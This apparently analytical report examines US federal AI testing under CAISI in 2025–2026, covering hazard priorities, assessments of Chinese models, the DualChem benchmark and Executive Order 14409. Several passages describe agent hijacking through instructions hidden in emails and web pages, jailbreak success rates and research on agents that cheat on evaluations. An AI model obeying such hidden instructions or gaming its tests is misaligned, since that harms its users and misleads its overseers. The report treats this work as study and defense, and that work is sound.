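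Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and some of the gravest worries about loss of control concern such systems. Federal testers who want to write about that danger now need a different term. The center's name also implies a judgment about how capable the technology is, which the center exists to measure. Testing is still possible despite both problems. In November 2026, CAISI asked for comments on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "Uplift" is the extra help that a model gives a person, an issue that Biden's order had already raised.

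### Where each hazard stands

The table compares the documents hazard by hazard. The June 2025 and current mission statements share a column because their lists match, and the terminology order has no column because it concerns only wording. A dash means the hazard is not in the document, except for the partner agreement, where it means the press accounts mention no change.

| Hazard | Partner agreement, March 2025 | Mission, June 2025 and late 2026 | Action Plan, July 2025 | "Woke AI" order, July 2025 | Consortium, May 2026 |
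|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | – | Named | Named | – | Attacks on models only |
| Biological | – | Named | Named | – | Named |
| Chemical | – | Named | Named | – | Named |
| Loss of control | – | Covert behavior, in adversaries' systems only | Research on control methods | – | – |
| Discrimination | Removed | – | NIST to delete references to DEI | Race and sex discrimination, as a part of "DEI" | "Bias" in a group's name, not in its tasks |
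| Misinformation | – | – | NIST to delete references | No mention by name, but models must be truthful | Named |
| Synthetic media | Labeling and provenance removed | – | Deepfakes as false evidence in court | – | – |
| Ideological bias | Added | – | Agencies to buy only "objective" models | Main subject | – |
| Foreign influence | – | Named | Tests of Chinese models for party talking points | – | – |

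No hazard appears in every column, and CAISI's mission is narrower than the Action Plan. It omits ideological bias, the subject Trump spoke about most heatedly. The White House addressed bias through purchasing rules and the partner agreement, and left the center's testers to work on weapons, hacking and foreign systems.

### Staff and leadership

A testing agenda also depends on having staff to carry it out. In February 2025, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and that the institute was "gutted". The institute had already lost its director, and its staff had not attended an international AI summit in Paris. The story's detailed figures cover postdoctoral researchers and the program that subsidizes chip factories, but not the institute. Fortune noted at the time that the reported cuts were inconsistent with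 Lutnick's praise for NIST's scientists and its AI work at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier.

The institute survived, and according to the slides from March 2026, it was testing models for general ability, for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and for the security of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). It was also examining Chinese models. It had agreements with leading developers, UK AISI, the research institute RAND, the evaluator METR and several universities. Some of the agreements gave it access to models before release and permission to attack them. The slides include no headcount or budget, so they don't show how many people left. They end with a request for advice on recruiting talented AI researchers, which the Action Plan had already made a priority. The February report was therefore a poor guide to what the administration wanted from the center,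 whatever happened to individual staff.

Control over the center then moved closer to the president. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help run CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to the two men. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That may be true, but the move would also put the people who oversee tests under the people who make AI policy and have the most to lose from an unfavorable test result.

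### How far the work changed

The clearest change is the program of tests on Chinese models, which the mission and the Action Plan both required. The slides also list five "focus areas" for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only the last two are safety work in any ordinary sense, and both concern security, while Kelly's emphasis on reducing the risks of models is gone.

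DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, shows how directly the government can choose a subject for testing. The data company Scale AI built it with CAISI and released it in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and synthesizing compounds. Each is "dual-use", meaning that the answer could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a poison. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered correctly about half the time. The best model scored about 67 percent.

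The models were better at chemistry than at judging risk. They often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they had identified a possible misuse. The researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but didn't find them. These results are relevant to weapons risk, but a question set measures only a model's knowledge and refusals, not how much the model helps a novice.

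Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that Scale had asked which area of national security to start with and that the government chose chemistry. He added that Scale could build similar tests in any field officials cared about. The lack of a similar benchmark for discrimination therefore reflects a choice more than a technical obstacle. But DualChem is weak evidence that Trump's new wording redirected the work. Scale and the institute announced their partnership in February 2025, before either the partner agreement or the new mission, and chemical weapons were already on Biden's list, so a second Biden administration might well have ordered the same test.

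Other work continued with little visible influence from the new documents. In January 2025 CAISI published experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page to make an AI agent leak data or run harmful code. About a year later it helped analyze a much larger study with UK AISI, several AI developers and Gray Swan, a company that hosts public red-teaming contests. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models.

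Attackers beat every model in the contest at least once, but some models resisted far better than others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on a well-defended model often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true, so testers can learn most by concentrating on the best-defended models. NIST does not name the contest's worst performers in its summary, although it does name the Chinese company DeepSeek when it mentions an earlier test.

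CAISI also published research on agents that cheat in evaluations to get higher scores. The work protects the accuracy of other tests. It also bears on loss of control, because a cheating agent is pursuing a goal in a way its testers did not intend. CAISI presents the research as part of measurement and agent security. Researchers can keep studying a neglected subject by classifying it under an approved heading, which offers some reassurance on the fourth question about an agenda, whether testers can raise a risk that nobody asked about. However, they can do this only as long as managers accept the label.

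### Whether the earlier work was political

The administration's defenders say it removed politics from the testing agenda. Lutnick spoke of censorship. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump denouncing "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom made a more testable version of the charge. In a public records request dated March 7, 2025, ADF (2025) asked NIST for the institute's Biden-era documents containing "misinformation", "disinformation", "harmful bias" or forms of "homogenize". Two of those terms match a heading in AI 600-1. The request cites a 2024 House committee report that accused Biden's government of trying to control AI to suppress free speech.

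The critics on the right had a point, because whoever tests a model for misinformation has to decide what is true. When a government agency does so on a disputed subject, developers may train their models to agree with it. Biden had also placed AI policy under an explicit commitment to equity, which many voters reject. But AI 600-1 was voluntary, and its list of risks is not evidence that anyone used it to silence a lawful opinion. Internal messages could contain such evidence, so the records request was reasonable, but the request itself included none.

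Critics of the new policy reply that Trump replaced one set of values with another. Biden had warned that careless use of AI had worsened inequality and caused new kinds of discrimination, and Brookings calls the view in Trump's order the inverse. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the policy a "witch hunt in academia", according to Biometric Update. The "truth-seeking" principle also raises the problem that conservatives saw in misinformation work, because an official has to know the truth before ruling that a vendor's model has departed from it.

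The same method could test for the biases that concern each side. Trump's order on "woke AI" cites a model that praised the achievements of every race but one. Testers would check for this by sending the same request many times, changing only the race, and comparing the answers. They would use the same procedure to check whether a model marks down job applicants with foreign names. Suppose NIST ran 500 pairs of such requests, covering white and Black applicants, men and women, and Christians and Muslims, and published every gap in either direction. It would be testing for "ideological bias" and discrimination at once, and neither party could change the results by changing what the test was called. CAISI's mission does not call for such a test, though the order does not forbid it.

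## US government tests of Chinese models

The Action Plan instructed CAISI to assess Chinese models, and by August 2026 CAISI had published five assessments, the last with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). All five cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. However, Moonshot AI had not yet released Kimi K3's weights when the testers examined it.

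| Published | Model | Developer | What the testers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, party narratives, adoption |
| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Ability, party narratives, adoption |
| May 1, 2026 | V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Ability, cost |
| July 17, 2026 (report dated July 8) | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | Ability, hijacking, jailbreaks, refusals |
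| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Cyber ability |

The center's published work on American models is older. NIST announced in late 2024 that the center was testing models jointly with UK AISI, and the two institutes published reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The model assessments in NIST's list of AI testing news in August 2026 were of Chinese models. The five newer assessments include American models only for comparison. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*), but CAISI published two assessments of Chinese models in July.

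### DeepSeek, September 2025

According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by an official who had led AI diplomacy at the State Department, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. Bad news about a Chinese model would have suited the administration, so slow publication alone is not evidence that someone disliked the findings.

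For the published evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

- The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and by the most on software engineering and cyber tasks.
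- One American model cost 35 percent less on average to reach similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to obey an attacker's hidden instructions.
- R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past safeguards. The American models answered 8 percent.
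- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models.

NIST's summary has no error ranges, and for hijacking it gives the ratio without the rates. A twelvefold difference could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent, and a company choosing a model would treat those very differently. The jailbreak rates, 94 and 8 percent, are easier to interpret, and the gap between them is too wide to blame on chance.

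Lutnick said in the same release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The scores support that only for some tasks. In December, CAISI reprinted the scores for eight benchmarks in its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight. It led by 65.6 percent to 36.7 percent on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but by only 89.8 to 89.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight and gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the group, on six.

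Lutnick added that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only one foreign company, China's DeepSeek. The hijacking and jailbreak results give businesses good reason to be careful with DeepSeek's models, but they aren't evidence about French or Korean models.

### What the critics said

Eric Hartford called CAISI's evaluation a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He has a stake in the argument because he makes models without the usual refusals, but several of his points are specific. He noted that CAISI had found no backdoors or spying in the weights, and that people who run the weights on their own computers send no data to China. He also objected that CAISI had left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, had not tested American models for American bias, and had used private benchmarks that nobody else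 could check.

The complaint about open models is partly wrong, since CAISI included one open American model, gpt-oss, but one model is a small sample. A company that releases weights cannot put the same filters around them as a company that sells access through its own servers, so comparing open Chinese models with mostly closed American ones mixes up the effects of nationality and openness. Hansen (2025) also noted that CAISI had not included Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Others had found that Grok generated misinformation and hateful language, so including it might have made the American average on safeguards look worse.

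Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, made a narrower technical criticism. CAISI's scores for DeepSeek were close to the company's own on general knowledge and science, but far lower on SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs. Lambert and Brand attributed the gap to a weak harness, the software that lets a model open files, run code and try again. Their download totals also differed greatly from CAISI's, because the totals depend on which models one counts and how one treats suspicious spikes.

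CAISI (2026) later acknowledged the problem with the harness in a footnote to its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It wrote that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions to the model, its harness and its compute limits. These factors also lower American models' scores, though not necessarily by the same amount.

The V4 assessment also gives evidence against the suspicion that CAISI picks tests to make Chinese models look bad. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. It found that V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. In 2025 CAISI had reported a cost advantage for the American side, so it has published cost findings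 in favor of both sides.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long and more careful than the 2025 press release. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June, but that it was behind the leading American models. The table shows some of the scores, in percent. The ranges are standard errors, and a 95 percent range is about twice as wide.

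| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn a known browser flaw into an attack | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
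| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.0 ± 3.5 |

The American lead is large in hacking and on PortBench. It is small or absent in science and mathematics, and the GPQA scores of GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are too close to rank. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 fairly in mathematics by using a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

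To test for agent hijacking, CAISI set up a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid an attacker's instructions in them. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and used whichever worked best against each model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system invent new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The second test covered only one malicious task and one entry point, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

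The results on misuse were also mixed. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking and tried 30 public jailbreaks on them. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the best jailbreak, and that jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI asked it to develop exploits step by step, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused in ten tasks. On sensitive biology questions, it complied more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones. The biology test measured only how willing a model was to answer and how detailed its answers were, so a confident wrong answer would count against it as much as a correct one.

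CAISI tested the American models and GLM-5.2 under different conditions. It used versions of the American models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, turned off for the ability tests, and turned these safeguards on for the security tests. It ran GLM-5.2 without added safeguards throughout, as a company hosting its own copy might do. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, and CAISI disclosed them all, but a reader who combines the results will picture an American product with both top hacking scores and top safeguards, and the public cannot buy such a product. CAISI also warned that GLM-5.2 might behave differently on Z.ai's own service, which it had not tested.

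Here the public framing stayed close to the data. CAISI (2026) repeated the report's main findings almost word for word on its release page, including the hedged judgment that GLM-5.2 was "potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models. The page did not include a triumphant quotation from a cabinet official.

### Many tests, one score

CAISI combines its benchmarks into a single score with item response theory, a method from school testing. The idea is that a student who solves hard questions deserves more credit than one who solves the same number of easy ones. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

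p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of solving it. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. CAISI computes the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of results, which for GLM-5.2 covered 35 models and 15 benchmarks. It then rescales the abilities so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model 400 points ahead of another would solve about 91 percent of the tasks on which the weaker model has a 50 percent chance.

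In the V4 assessment, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800 ± 28 (95 percent intervals). The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of success. CAISI converts such gaps into time by finding when an American model first reached a similar score. V4's score was close to GPT-5's, and GPT-5 was eight months older, so CAISI reported a lag of "about 8 months".

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, although GLM-5.2 is close to the frontier in mathematics and well behind in hacking. Benchmarks that nearly every model passes do little to distinguish between models, so the few hard ones largely determine the gap. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced V4's low score mainly to three of the nine benchmarks: PortBench, the hacking puzzles, and an abstract reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2. CAISI had run only some of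 the hacking puzzles on V4 and estimated the rest. A similar index from the research group Epoch AI puts the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months. Brand and Lambert argue that both indexes use simple harnesses and miss what models can do with better software. Brand thinks the true gap is smaller than Lambert does.

CAISI's figures also depend on the model and the subject. It matched GLM-5.2 to an American model about six months older overall, but to one only about four months older in hacking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI ran its own cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro and concluded that open models had been catching up with closed ones in hacking that year. The headline figure of eight months was therefore a fair reading of one set of tests, but a poor guide to hacking ability, the danger that most worried officials.

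The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) has similar limits. It estimates the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the range is wide. It puts GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on that benchmark, while CAISI's report from the same month gives 21.4 ± 0.9 percent. The difference is larger than chance would normally produce, so the test setups probably differed.

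The testers also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers led with the finding that it was "significantly below" the frontier, but they also reported that it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and that the network had no active defenders.

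### The test for party narratives

CAISI has published results on political narratives for only two of the five assessments, the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation and the one on Kimi K2 Thinking. The testers ask politically sensitive questions and count how many of the CCP's talking points each answer supports. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek's answers contained the talking points 5 percent of the time in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models. The headline claim of "four times as many" therefore fits the Chinese answers. In English, which most American users would see, the difference was two or three percentage points.

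Language mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, about 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its question set by then and warned readers not to compare these scores with the earlier ones. CAISI also called the result "censorship", although repeating a party line is a different failure from refusing to answer.

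Other researchers have also found this bias. All six Chinese models tested in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) failed its benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty. DeepSeek R1 scored zero out of ten in both Chinese and English, and its written reasoning included a reminder to convey Beijing's position. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) located an internal feature in R1 and in Alibaba's Qwen3 that is linked to Chinese government positions. The researchers measured how strengthening and weakening the feature affected answers to 30 neutrally worded questions.

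However, the size of the bias depends on the setup. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. R1 differed clearly from the other models, but a version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. Most of the comparison models were Western, and the researchers cautioned that Asian ones might have produced a different result.

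American models have a smaller version of the same problem. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, apparently because the material was in their training data. This may help explain why the American models in CAISI's test scored above zero.

CAISI has not publicly answered Hartford's question about American bias. It makes sense to begin with China because, as Hartford concedes, Chinese law censors models there. But the US government now has its own views on what models should say, as the order on "woke AI" showed. Testing American models with the same method, using White House talking points in place of the Chinese Communist Party's, could show whether American companies have begun to tilt their products toward the government.

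### Why publish only one side?

The case for testing Chinese models in public is strong. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes wide adoption around the world, and AP (2026) reported in July that the models were also gaining ground in the United States. Their developers have no testing agreement with Washington, so CAISI cannot get a flaw fixed by reporting it privately, and publication is the main way to warn users. According to a Just Security article, American developers publish extensive safety documents while Chinese developers do not. The article also says that Britain's institute had published results only on American systems until 2026, so CAISI's reports also corrected an imbalance.

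CAISI also tests American models. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes 2026 agreements in which Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the center early access to models, often with safeguards reduced or removed. The administration did not disclose the terms. Confidentiality may be a condition of access, because the companies take part voluntarily and could stop if CAISI published everything it found.

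Even so, the public gets a lopsided picture. Suppose CAISI tests ten Chinese and ten American models and finds a serious flaw in four of each. If it publishes the Chinese results and sends the American ones privately to the developers, the public learns of four seriously flawed Chinese models and no American ones. The developers' own safety documents fill part of the gap, but companies have an interest in making their own models look safe.

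The ability tests also show that a strength can be hard to tell from a flaw. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the best American models developed the most serious type of exploit on an average of 20 out of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none. A commerce secretary can call this American leadership, but a hospital worried about hackers might reasonably want a report on the American models first. Closed models have safeguards that outsiders cannot simply delete, which reduces the risk. An independent public test could show how well those safeguards hold.

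The second question about an agenda is whether testers would run the same test whatever answer they expected. CAISI does well on this for the models it chooses to test, since it committed to benchmarks in advance and published results that favored Chinese developers. But politics influences which models it chooses. CAISI could reduce this distortion without breaking its agreements by running its hijacking and jailbreak tests on the public versions of every widely used model, as any customer could, and publishing the results in one table.

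### How politicians used the results

Members of Congress began using the DeepSeek evaluation within days. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), Representative Darin LaHood said he hoped the evaluation would win bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment the US government had paid carriers to remove.

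A Just Security article goes further, proposing to use test results to decide which Chinese models American companies may host. It argues that restrictions based on published evidence would be more credible abroad and more likely to survive in court. It also claims that CAISI has found ideological alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in both English and Chinese, but CAISI's published results do not support this. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as aligned as R1-0528 in Chinese and less aligned in English, and CAISI's three 2026 assessments include no narrative test.

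In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, including at Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said NIST had identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. CAISI had ranked GLM-5.2 first as of June, but Kimi K3 overtook it in July. The chairmen were discussing a newer Zhipu model from September, so they relied on either an outdated ranking or a later judgment that is not in the five assessments.

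The chairmen's conclusion also differed from Lutnick's. He had presented Chinese models as weak and therefore unsafe to rely on, while they warned that the models were dangerous because they had nearly caught up in hacking. Both can be true, because a model can be good at attacking others and bad at resisting attack, and Chinese models improved a great deal in the year between the two statements. But with both arguments in use, almost any score CAISI publishes, high or low, can be used to argue against Chinese models.

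According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the 12 recommendations in the chairmen's report include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, building up American open-weight alternatives, and systematically evaluating Chinese models. If the American alternatives go into the same systems, buyers will need those models to undergo the same tests.

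## The 2026 halt on public reports and the classified cyber tests

While CAISI was publishing reports on Chinese models, an American model changed what the White House wanted from its testers. In April 2026 Anthropic held back the full release of Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to a small group of companies and organizations, which used the model to look for weaknesses before attackers could. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) calls Mythos the first model to trigger panic, and by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it. Such a model could help banks and hospitals repair their systems or help criminals shut those systems down.

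The Trump administration had opposed most oversight of AI developers, but Fortune (2026) reported in May that worries about Anthropic's Mythos had led the administration to consider reviewing advanced models before release. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

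### The May agreements

On May 5, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can join through the TRAINS task force. The announcement covers national security risks in general and does not single out hacking. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

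NIST added that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The public had seen reports on only a handful, so most of the center's work was already confidential before the halt.

The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that on May 11 the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's own site. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had been told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on an executive order (Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026)). NIST's text contains nothing that would help an attacker, so security is a poor explanation for the removal. If the source is right, the White House probably did not want CAISI to advertise a role that the order might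 give to someone else.

### Who would run the tests

CAISI was in a weak position to defend its role. Congress has never written its duties into law (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*), so a president can move them to another office. Its budget is $10 million a year. In April its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, reportedly lasted four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

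Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Kratsios were already helping Lutnick run the center. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then prevailed over Commerce, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's unnamed sources described the order as a win for both men. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

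People outside the agencies also shaped the order. A draft gave the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, but Trump postponed the signing hours before it was due (CyberScoop). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as White House AI czar in March but still advised the White House, wanted a lighter version. According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), he got the period cut to 30 days and kept participation voluntary, while others wanted to make it mandatory.

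### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defense. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or payment systems.

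| Question | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| Who designs the benchmark? | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the Homeland Security agency for cyber defense), in consultation with the national cyber director, the science adviser and NIST |
| Who decides which models are covered? | The NSA's director sets the threshold, on the most natural reading. The order names no official to judge individual models. |
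| Who may share the results? | The order names no one clearly. Agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". |
| Who selects the trusted partners? | Developers and the government together |
| Which hazards does the benchmark cover? | "Advanced cyber capabilities" |
| Must developers take part? | No. The order rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing. |

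The order is ambiguous about the NSA's power. In one sentence, it directs the agencies to develop the benchmark, determine the threshold and share assessments. In the next, it assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, takes this to mean that the director decides when to share assessments. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, thinks the director decides which models are covered. The wording best fits a third reading, that the director sets the threshold, because the threshold is the only thing the order directs anyone to "determine" in the earlier sentence.

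On Budd's reading, the head of an intelligence agency decides whether outside researchers see any results. On the other two readings, no particular official makes that decision. Nobody has to inform the public under any of the three.

NIST has a say in the benchmark's design, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about the determination. The order does not mention CAISI. Asked about this, a White House spokeswoman told Axios that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

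The new benchmark covers cyberattacks but not the other two dangers that Biden's order singled out, weapons of mass destruction and evasion of human control. It also leaves out discrimination, misinformation and every other harm on NIST's 2024 list that is unrelated to hacking. A model that could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus would fall below the threshold if it was mediocre at hacking.

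The choice of cyberattack as the priority was public, and Trump justified it in the order by arguing that advanced AI has created new national security problems that agencies must handle together. Mythos was recent evidence for this. The first of the four questions about an agenda is whether officials stated a reason that others can dispute. They did, so by that test the choice was ordinary priority-setting, but the secrecy that followed is harder to classify.

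### The pause on public reports

On June 9, a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, Cairncross was one of those officials. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government. The Journal linked the instruction to concern that people might misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

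Thirty-eight days after the Journal's story, on July 17, CAISI published its next assessment, of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on July 23. So public reports resumed, but only on Chinese models. It is not publicly known whether officials lifted the pause, exempted foreign models or approved the two reports one at a time.

Outsiders could not have detected the pause without the leak. CAISI's first three assessments of Chinese models had appeared 73 and 140 days apart, so the 77-day gap that included the pause was not unusual. The last known report on an American model had come out 18 months before the instruction, which therefore made an existing lack of reports official at a time when American models were becoming much more dangerous.

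CAISI then stopped releasing its reports again. In August members of Congress asked why, and on November 8 the center was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Other kinds of work did come out in the fall, including the DualChem chemistry benchmark and draft guidance on measuring how much help a model gives a person. But Scale AI, not the center, ran the DualChem tests, and the guidance is about methods.

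### Restrictions on two Anthropic models

Three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, the version for the general public with extra safeguards, had come out that week. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that campaigns against abuse of executive power. Access stopped worldwide, probably because Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign. The bureau had never used export controls this way.

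The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that the bureau had apparently acted on a tip from another company about a loophole in the models' safeguards. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent. The new classified benchmark did not exist yet. The bureau first restored Mythos 5 to an undisclosed group of partners, then lifted all restrictions on June 30.

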